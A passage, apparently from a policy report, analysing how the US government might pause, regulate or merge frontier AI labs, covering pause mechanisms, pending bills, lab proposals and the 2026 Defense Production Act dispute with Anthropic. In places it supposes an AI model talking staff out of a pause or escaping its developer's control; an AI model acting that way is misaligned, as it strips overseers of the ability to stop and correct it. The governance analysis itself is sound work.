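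Hastings-Woodhouse would give a civilian board of experts the final say on technical safety. An act of Congress would let the board approve or forbid the training of larger models and particular uses of them inside the project. To limit the board's power, she would leave strategy toward other countries to someone else. By contrast, the committee in *AI 2027* is made up of executives and officials who would lose power by slowing down. Independent experts may also be hard to find after a merger, because the project might employ most of the people who understand frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from outside research groups such as METR.

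Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by contacting one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so the model could not talk them out of the pause. Whoever requested the pause might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a credible threat would go to the board and a senior official a few hours later. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that a saboteur could abuse this system. Having another team quickly review each request before any pause would guard better against sabotage, but it might be too slow if a model were escaping.

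A supermajority of the board would also have to approve each major step, such as starting a training run or first using a model inside the project. For each step, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. Resuming training after a pause would require a supermajority too.

This rule could have changed the race ending. If OpenBrain's safety team had been able to pause Agent-4 in September, and restarting it had required a two-thirds vote, seven of the committee's ten members would have had to agree. Only six voted to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses to be necessary, because nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. But with China two months behind, the project's leaders would be under great pressure to weaken the rule.

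### Speed, cooperation and the law

The White House makes its contingency plan in August, and OpenBrain has its rivals' compute by December. That is very fast for a change this large, since Congress took three months in 1918 just to settle the railroads' terms. OpenBrain would also have to adapt its software to other companies' machines and deal with the customers who were using them. OpenBrain and DeepCent are tied in December, so the United States could lose the lead that the merger was supposed to protect if the merger were delayed by a few months.

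The merger also depends on unusually cooperative executives. The leaders of the trailing companies want to keep some power and distrust OpenBrain's safety record. In return for a place in the project, they accept token payments for their compute and do not sue. *AI 2027* puts the cost of the world's active AI compute at $1 trillion in 2026. At that price, the 30 percent that OpenBrain gains would be worth about $300 billion. Seats on the committee might satisfy the executives, but their shareholders would get no such reward and could sue the directors for giving the assets away.

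Most researchers matter less in the AI 2027 scenario than they would in a merger today. By June 2027, OpenBrain could lose all its human staff and its research would slow by only half. Resignations would do much more damage if the government merged the labs at an earlier threshold, when models were skilled hackers but not yet skilled researchers. Even in the scenario, employees have enough influence in October to save their chief executive's job.

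Strict vetting could also drive away people the project needs. The Harrises consider insiders a major security risk and say that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals. In *AI 2027*, the push for security clearances sidelines some foreigners, along with people who sympathize with AI safety and might become whistleblowers. But a leak alerts the public to Agent-4 and brings pressure on the committee to slow down, and that leak might never have happened if the project had removed every likely whistleblower.

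The legal basis for the merger is weak without the companies' consent, and it is disputed whether the DPA allows such a transfer at all. If the executives resisted, Kokotajlo and colleagues write, the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". In AI 2027, the trailing labs have good reason to cooperate because they have nearly lost the race. In the 2026 variant, the president takes most of the compute from the lab that had been winning. That lab would have far more reason to sue, but nobody in the variant does.

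## Bills and company proposals that name a trigger

In *AI 2027*, the White House decides as events unfold when to merge the labs. Several bills and company proposals from 2025 and 2026 would instead specify in advance when the government should step in. Most would then block a model or gather information about it. Only one bill mentions nationalization, and only OpenAI's charter promises help to a competitor.

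### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 order. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data, model weights and detailed information about how they trained the model. The department would offer classified tests, including attempts by expert teams to break the model's safeguards, and report the risks to the developer.

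A developer that refused to take part or to supply the materials could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The minimum fine for a year would be $365 million, less than 0.03 percent of the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in 2026, though the bill sets no maximum. The bill bans release on no other grounds and gives the department no power to fail a model, so a developer that cooperated could release its model however badly the tests went.

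Hawley and Blumenthal define artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics: it can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad goals, it can match or exceed people's mental abilities in most domains, and it may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly defeat human control and endanger humanity. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, so this definition is closer to what others call AGI. Two officials could easily disagree about whether a model meets it, depending on how they read "long stretches", "most domains" and "plausibly".

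The definition matters most for the clause requiring the program to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The senators do not specify who would decide that or how likely it must be. The options would only be proposals, and Congress would have to pass another law before the government could take over a lab. The department's first plan for permanent oversight would be due 360 days after enactment, with yearly updates, whereas in *AI 2027* the White House draws up its merger plan and carries it out in about four months.

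The duty to disclose might help a later takeover more than the nationalization clause would. Presidents have no clear power to make labs reveal unpatented training methods, and this bill would give the Energy Department that power. The department could end up holding the weights of every American frontier model, with a staff that had tested them all. It would also become a major target for spies, and the bill sets no security standard for the material it collects.

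The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models the program covers, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Requiring Congress's approval is a serious weakness because compute limits go out of date within months. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, could update its list of fissionable materials by itself.

In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a writer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the bill as a foundation for preventing catastrophe, despite "a handful of small issues". The institute's governance team opposes a national project to build superintelligence, so the bill can appeal to people who want the information but oppose nationalization. As of mid-2026, the bill had not moved since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's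 *S. 2938*. It will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before their public release but have no power to block the release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the company would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty.

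OpenAI argues that CAISI needs expertise and credibility before it takes on more duties, and that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper. An understaffed agency with a veto might well hold up harmless models and still miss dangerous ones. But models with unfamiliar abilities will probably take the longest to evaluate, so missing the evaluation deadline is most likely to benefit the companies whose models officials understand least.

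OpenAI's proposal gives no figure for the compute or harm that would make an evaluation mandatory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a close reading of the proposal, concludes that most of what the system needs, including the threshold definitions, does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to do much of the work.

The blueprint's closest link to late consolidation is what it would have CAISI monitor. OpenAI wants regular outside assessments of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and of powerful models that companies use only internally. If the assessments showed one lab pulling far ahead of its rivals, a government might want to merge the labs. CAISI would use the findings to advise policymakers on whether more safeguards were necessary, but OpenAI does not specify a result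 that would require action.

### Anthropic's power to block

Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, under which the government could block dangerous models. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the senators' figure, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A small startup with a dangerous model could therefore be exempt, and Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capability may make sense later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that chief executive Dario Amodei thought even more aggressive regulation might become necessary if AI grew more threatening.

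Anthropic leaves the choice of enforcement system to policymakers. In one version, an agency could act if a company skipped a required evaluation or used an evaluator who was biased, was unqualified or lacked enough time and access. It could also act if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the company's safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

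To prevent abuse, Congress could make the agency go to court first. It could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second restriction would stop officials from blocking a model they thought dangerous if the company had followed the rules and a qualified evaluator had missed the danger. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, rejects such dependence on private evaluators and argues that the government must always be able to act when they fail.

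Anthropic's framework defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of "significant death, injury, or damage," without a casualty figure, and recommends following the definition in SB 53, a California law. A draft bill that Anthropic pitched to members of Congress, and that Politico obtained in October, does include a figure. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The reported list omits automated AI research, which the framework covers.

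Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. TechCrunch questioned whether the money might influence them anyway.

The 50-person threshold specifies how large the harm must be, but not how likely. Suppose one model has a 1 percent chance of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people, and another has a 90 percent chance of causing one that kills 40 and injures nobody else. Expected deaths are 10 for the first model and 36 for the second, but only the first could meet the threshold. A judge would still have to decide whether a 1 percent chance was enough.

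TechCrunch also thought the listed dangers were somewhat remote from the hacking by AI agents that had worried the industry that summer. None of the incidents the labs had disclosed seems to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that hacks could still qualify, because the test covers future risk, but Commerce would have to convince a judge that a much worse attack was imminent. The threshold is therefore cautious for blocking a release, but it would be very low for nationalizing an industry, since governments usually manage a risk of 50 serious injuries by regulation.

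### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, uses the same casualty and damage figures. The July text goes further than Anthropic's draft because it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model without asking a judge. The suspension could also cover the model's development and its use inside the company, which matters if the danger arises before release.

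The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without notice if the danger was too imminent to allow it. If a lab received the order on March 1, it would have until March 11 to request a hearing, and if it requested one on March 11, the secretary would have until April 10 to decide. The provisional order would lapse by April 15 unless a final order replaced it. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on fresh findings. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office gives the civil penalty as up to $10 million a day for each violation, and willful violations would be crimes.

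Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the order until it became final. A lab could therefore be suspended for 45 days before a judge considered whether the secretary had the facts right. By comparison, the steel companies had their mills back after 55 days in 1952. A court could overturn the final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, which would be hard for a lab to show in a technical dispute.

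The sponsors define an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which requires the risk to be near, but not necessarily the harm. One secretary might decide that a model with poor security already posed a present risk of an attack years from now, while another might wait until an attack was close. Both readings are reasonable, so who is secretary could matter as much as the figure of 50 people.

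The bill's reporting rules are much broader than this emergency power. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that a company would have to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights even if nobody had been harmed. The government would therefore learn of many warning signs that would not justify an emergency order.

The July text would also make late consolidation legally harder. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to this section of the bill. If Congress passed this text and a president then used the Defense Production Act to take compute from several labs because their models were dangerous, the takeover would fall into Justice Jackson's weakest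 category of presidential power. The president might instead cite the race with China as the reason, but the labs would reply that danger was a substantial part of it.

There is a good case for such a limit. According to Bot Mutiny, export controls had shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models that summer after a series of hurried phone calls, and some in the industry feared that officials would impose further restrictions on a whim. Anthropic's draft likewise bars any other "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model. But if Congress wanted to keep late consolidation available, it would have to write an exception into either text.

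LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Trahan has since revised it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a competing bill one day after the date on the July text. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes how the bill would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. To pass both bills, Congress would first have to settle which department was in charge.

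By December there were stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with a draft SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would go furthest by requiring approval before any release of an advanced model. None would override stronger state laws, although the July text of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state rules on several of the same subjects.

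### OpenAI's promise to assist a competitor

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a trigger for voluntary consolidation. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition.

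OpenAI would have to judge its rival's values and chances of success, and labs keep much of the evidence about their progress secret. Some forecasts, including the *AI 2027* team's latest, suggest that the condition on timing may already hold, but OpenAI could still say that no rival was safety-conscious enough or that it expected to get there first. Even if every lab made the same promise, none would step aside as long as each believed it was ahead.

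It is unclear how much force the promise still has. It was a statement of company policy, and rivals would struggle to enforce it. OpenAI has since become a public benefit corporation with outside shareholders, who might sue if its directors gave the company's compute to a competitor. OpenAI was still competing with the other frontier labs in December 2026. In its June blueprint, it argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI development, a position that gives Congress a larger role than the charter did.

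### What each trigger would do

The table compares the texts, using the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Text | What is measured | Who decides | How fast | What follows | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Training compute; later, whether superintelligence seems likely | Energy Department advises; Congress decides | First plan within 360 days | Testing, then options that include nationalization | None specified |
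| OpenAI blueprint | Capabilities and safeguards | The developer, after a CAISI evaluation | A deadline Congress would set | Published findings and advice | No blocking order to appeal |
| Anthropic framework | Compliance and catastrophic risk | An agency or a court | Fast-track or provisional action in imminent cases | Fines, blocked releases or limits on use | Court approval first, or quick review afterward |
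| Anthropic draft bill | Imminent risk to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Evaluators report within 72 hours | A halt to the model | The judge rules before any halt |
| FRONTIER Act | Same figures, in a single incident | Commerce secretary | Immediately, if necessary | Suspension for 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Hearing, then court after a final order |
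| OpenAI charter | A rival's chance of building AGI within about two years | OpenAI | No deadline | OpenAI assists the rival | None |

None of these bills or proposals would let the government merge the labs when a threshold is crossed. The blocking proposals would leave each company with its own weights, staff and compute. Blocking is enough if the main danger is a careless release, but it does less to stop several labs from racing one another. The secretary could stop that race with a FRONTIER order suspending development at every leading lab, but only if each lab's model met the test.

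The secretary could still suspend the most dangerous models to give Congress time to decide whether to merge the labs and what to pay their owners. A provisional order followed by one final order could last up to 135 days without renewal, longer than Congress needed to set terms for the railroads in 1918. This would work if consolidation could wait four months, but not if a model had already escaped or a Chinese lab was about to take the lead.

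Vague terms matter more in some texts than in others. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a wrong guess about whether superintelligence seems likely would produce an unnecessary or late report. Misreading "imminent" under the FRONTIER Act could shut down a company's main product or leave a dangerous model running. Anthropic's draft leaves less to discretion by involving a judge, but the judge would depend heavily on experts whom the labs may have paid.

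The proposals also differ in what happens while officials are unsure. Under OpenAI's plan, the company can release its model once the deadline passes. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, a model can stay in use until someone makes the case against it. The MONITOR Act would instead hold back an advanced model until the regulator approved it.

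## The 2026 threat to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills to block dangerous models, so a president who wanted to act against a frontier lab would have had to rely on older laws. People who plan for late consolidation usually have the Defense Production Act (DPA) in mind. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic. The dispute was over contract terms, and nobody claimed that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. But the threat led lawyers to examine what the act would let the government demand from a frontier lab, and much of their reasoning also applies to a takeover.

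### Anthropic's refusals and the Pentagon's threats

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those limits at first. It granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

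In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on surveillance and on killing without human control. Chief executive Dario Amodei argued that lawmakers had not written the surveillance laws with AI in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met him on February 24, 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied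 that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. The largest cloud companies sell computing to the military and rent it to Anthropic, so if they had fully complied, Anthropic would have lost much of its compute. Hegseth never invoked the DPA. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator was still emailing Amodei about a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

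### The lawsuits

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on March 26, and the government appealed in April, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief in the other case. On August 27 Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that the law did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. The DPA threat counted against the government, because Hegseth was unlikely to have considered making the military depend on a company he believed to be a saboteur.

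The government did better in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to pause the other designation while the case went on (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). Anthropic cannot alter a model that the military is already running, but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version in training and that the military could not keep using old versions forever. It also held that the government did not have to show a bad motive.

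Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

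Neither court decided whether the Pentagon could have used the DPA. The designation lets the government stop buying from a lab and discourage others from resisting its terms, but it does not give the government the lab's weights or compute. A president would need a power to compel the lab to provide them.

### What the act allows

Title I of the act contains the powers of compulsion. The most common is the priority order, which federal officials call a rated order. An order rated DO goes ahead of all ordinary business, and one rated DX goes ahead of both ordinary business and DO orders. In December 2026, the Interior Department issued a rule for using these powers in the energy industry. Under the rule, a company generally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, 10 for a DX order, and two days for certain emergency orders, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim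 rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026).

Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract if he finds the company capable of performing it, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he considers necessary or appropriate. Rozenshtein (2026) gives the main precedents in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian production during the Korean War, and redirected vaccines, test kits and medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, found that presidents have barely used allocation since Korea. He describes its wording as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

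Commerce Department regulations divide allocation orders into three kinds. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for orders the government expects to place. An allotment caps how much of a resource a company may use for a given purpose. A directive requires a company to take or avoid certain actions, such as stopping production of an item or switching a facility to another use. The directive matters most for late consolidation because it comes closest to an order to stop training a model or to train a different one.

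The act limits these powers. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the military's needs would otherwise cause serious disruption and hardship in that market. Interior's rule requires written findings from the secretary and approval from the president. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, which is small for a company worth a trillion dollars, and up to a year in prison, which would probably worry executives more. The government can also ask a court to enforce an order.

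Title III lets the government use money instead of orders to expand production that national defense needs. The government can lend to companies, guarantee their loans, buy their output or promise to buy it. On October 22, 2026, Trump invoked the act for petroleum. His memorandum authorized the Pentagon to use purchasing and financial tools for oil exploration, production and refining, but named no projects, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). The administration said the money would increase refining and lower fuel prices, but experts doubted this (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026)). Funds from the act also helped pay for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026)).

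In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. A president could use Title III to build a secure data center for a national AI project, or to subsidize one lab until its rivals fell behind. But companies can refuse the money, so a president cannot use Title III to merge labs that want to stay independent.

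Title VII includes the power to gather information, which President Biden used for AI in Executive Order 14110. The 2023 order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological data. Companies also had to report large computing clusters, including any that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster running at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Developers had to report their training plans and test results, who owned the weights, and how they protected them, but they did not have to hand the weights over.

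Rozenshtein points out that Republicans called even those reports overreach. Trump has since revoked the order, but a later president could require the reports again without Congress, as long as Title VII is in force. The reports would help the government judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. The order also makes it harder for a lab to argue that the DPA does not apply to AI at all. But a duty to report on a model is very different from a duty to supply one, and Hegseth was apparently threatening to use Title I.

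### Existing products and new ones

Hegseth wanted to use Claude without certain restrictions, on terms that Anthropic offered to nobody. Whether the DPA would have let him demand this depends on whether Claude without the restrictions counts as a new product and, if so, whether the government can compel a company to supply a product it does not already make.

Baker reports that the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) believe the government can demand new products. He doubts it, because Congress should have stated such a large power clearly and did not. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support him. They let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is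 for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. Commerce can override any of these exceptions, but the company could still argue in court that the act itself does not authorize the order.

The Pentagon's best argument was that Claude is the same model with or without the restrictions. Judge Lin's findings support this, because she found that the limits on military use existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government could also have relied on allocation, since the act lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could have replied that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, just as an insurer that covers houses against fire does not also sell flood insurance. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the act applies to AI, thought that neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought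 the breadth of the allocation power favored the government.

The government's position would have been weaker if it had demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Dropping a contract term does not remove the refusals that a model learns in training, so the Pentagon would have needed new weights if the military's version had refused to select targets. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The act gives the government some support, since it defines services to include work needed to develop a critical technology. But Rozenshtein compares the situation with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. A federal judge in New York refused one of those requests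 because Congress had not granted the power. The comparison is of limited help to Anthropic, however, because the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law than the DPA.

### The major questions doctrine and the First Amendment

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they read an old or general law as giving the executive a power of vast economic and political importance. In 2021, for example, the Supreme Court blocked a nationwide ban on evictions during the pandemic. The government had relied on a 1944 public health law that allowed measures to stop the spread of disease, and the justices doubted that Congress had meant it to authorize an eviction ban. Rozenshtein points to the 2026 ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs as another example, though only three of the six justices in that majority relied on the doctrine.

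The doctrine is less of a threat to the DPA than it was to the tariffs, because Congress plainly wrote the act to let presidents give orders to industry. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, thinks the act seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control". The act's original purpose gives courts a reason to read it broadly when the military needs more of something. But the less an order has to do with supplying the military, the more evidence a judge would want that Congress had authorized it.

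The First Amendment would matter most if the government tried to change what a model does. Anthropic could argue that training is a kind of editing, and that an order to remove Claude's refusals would make the company express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in 2024 that some choices about what an algorithm shows people are protected speech, but several justices were skeptical about how far that protection extends. An order to move chips from one data center to another would not, on its face, raise a free speech question.

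An otherwise lawful order could fail if the government issued it to punish criticism. Lin ruled against the Pentagon partly for that reason. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech, but it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. If a president merged the labs and gave control to a rival of a lab that had been an outspoken critic, that lab would raise the same argument, and the result would depend on what officials had said in public and in their emails.

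Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to respond to a DPA order by complying under protest and asking a judge to block it temporarily, which courts can sometimes do within days. He also thought Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat alone persuaded the company to give in. Other leading labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic still refused, so an uncertain legal threat may not be enough to move a lab that cares strongly about the issue.

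### Priority access to models

Consolidation would require the government to do much more than get Claude on new terms. The simplest step would be for it to use the labs' best models before other customers. The DPA clearly allows this for models already on sale, and the government could place such orders with all five frontier labs at once. This priority would help officials test the models or use them to defend networks against an attack.

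However, labs might not sell their most dangerous models. A lab that kept a model for its own researchers could reject a priority order under the exception for items made only for its own use. Commerce could override the exception, but the government would then be asking for something the lab had never supplied, which would reopen the dispute over new products. A threshold that relied on priority orders could therefore fail for the models it was meant to cover.

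### Transfer of compute to one lab

The government has a good argument for moving compute, because cloud companies already rent it to anyone who pays. It could do this without approaching the rival labs. A company with a rated contract must pass the rating on to its suppliers. If the government gave one lab such a contract to build a model for national defense, the lab would place rated orders for the computing it needed, and the cloud companies would have to fill them before serving anyone else.

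A cloud company with 100,000 chips might have 20,000 idle, 50,000 serving a rival lab and 30,000 serving other customers. If the chosen lab places a rated order for 60,000, the cloud company must take at least 40,000 from its existing customers. It could take them all from the rival lab, or it could halve every customer's share, in which case the rival would lose 25,000. A rated order leaves that choice to the cloud company. With an allocation order, the government could make the rival lose all 40,000. The act protects a company from damages for complying with an order, so the rival would probably have to sue the government instead of the cloud company.

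The government would have a harder time taking compute that a lab owns and uses only for itself. It would probably need an allocation directive, and it would no longer be buying a service that the owner normally sells. Korean War rationing is a partial precedent, because the government told companies how much copper they could use in their own factories. But it was dividing a scarce metal among thousands of users, and a judge might be less willing to let it take nearly all of one company's compute and give it to a direct competitor. The labs would argue that Congress meant to supply the military, not to let the president choose an industry's winner. The forced merger in *AI 2027* depends on this kind of transfer, which the government would have a better chance of imposing where cloud companies own the compute than where the labs do.

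### Handover of weights

Most closed labs sell a model's answers but not its weights, so an order for the weights would usually be for something they do not supply. The military's version of Claude is a less clear case, because Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or a contractor to run on military systems. The government could argue that a copy of that model is an existing product, but it would have more trouble arguing that Anthropic also sells the right to give the copy to OpenAI for further training.

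The act defines materials to include the technical information needed to use them, which helps the government somewhat. If the government lawfully obtained a model, it might be able to demand instructions for running it. A demand for the methods used to train the next model would be harder to defend, because nobody needs those to run the current one. A merged project would want those training methods most, followed by the labs' strongest unreleased weights. The labs could mount a good defense against demands for either, and the government would have to compensate them if it won.

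### A merger or a halt to training

Title I does not mention combining companies or transferring their shares. The president can tell a lab whom to serve and on what conditions, but a lab that obeyed every order would still have its own directors, staff and owners. He could try to force a merger indirectly by taking so much compute from the other labs that they had to sell. A court that saw this as the purpose of the orders would probably apply the major questions doctrine, because Congress did not clearly authorize the president to reorganize an industry.

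Whether the Defense Production Act allows the government to halt training is a closer question. Commerce's regulations allow directives that stop production or forbid the use of a facility, and in 1950 the government used similar powers to stop the construction of entertainment venues and save building materials for defense. The act also counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defense, so a president could argue that a model able to shut down power grids must not finish training. The labs would answer that the 1950 restrictions freed up steel and other materials for the military, whereas a halt to training would free up nothing the military wanted. The government's case would be stronger if it planned to give the idle compute to its own project. If it wanted everyone to stop, including itself, it would be using a law about production to ban a product, and it would probably lose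 unless the emergency was obvious and the halt was short.

### A merger by consent

Cooperation would be much easier if the labs wanted it, but antitrust law would still be an obstacle. Competitors generally may not agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement among labs to pause training could look like an agreement to do that. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they treated the company leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

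Section 708 of the DPA already provides something like an antitrust waiver. The president, or an official acting for him, can bring competitors together to write a voluntary agreement if conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. A federal official must run the meetings and certify that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it. In 2020, FEMA used the section to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic.

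A company sued under the antitrust laws can then defend itself by showing that it was developing or carrying out the agreement and kept to its terms. The defense fails if the other side proves that the company was trying to break the antitrust laws. It covers only what companies do within the process, so it would not protect earlier public statements like those in the September lawsuit. The section offers some protection against customers who sue over broken contracts, but no comparable protection against shareholders who think their directors have given away too much.

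Section 708 would suit a joint safety program, a shared training run or a coordinated pause better than a full merger. Its drafters had in mind companies that cooperate temporarily and remain separate, and it is doubtful that its antitrust defense would cover a permanent merger. Participation is also voluntary, so a lab that thought it was ahead could stay out, and the labs that joined would have to decide whether to pause without it. Still, officials could draft a Section 708 agreement before any model crossed a threshold, which would save time if the labs later agreed to merge.

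### How long the act lasts

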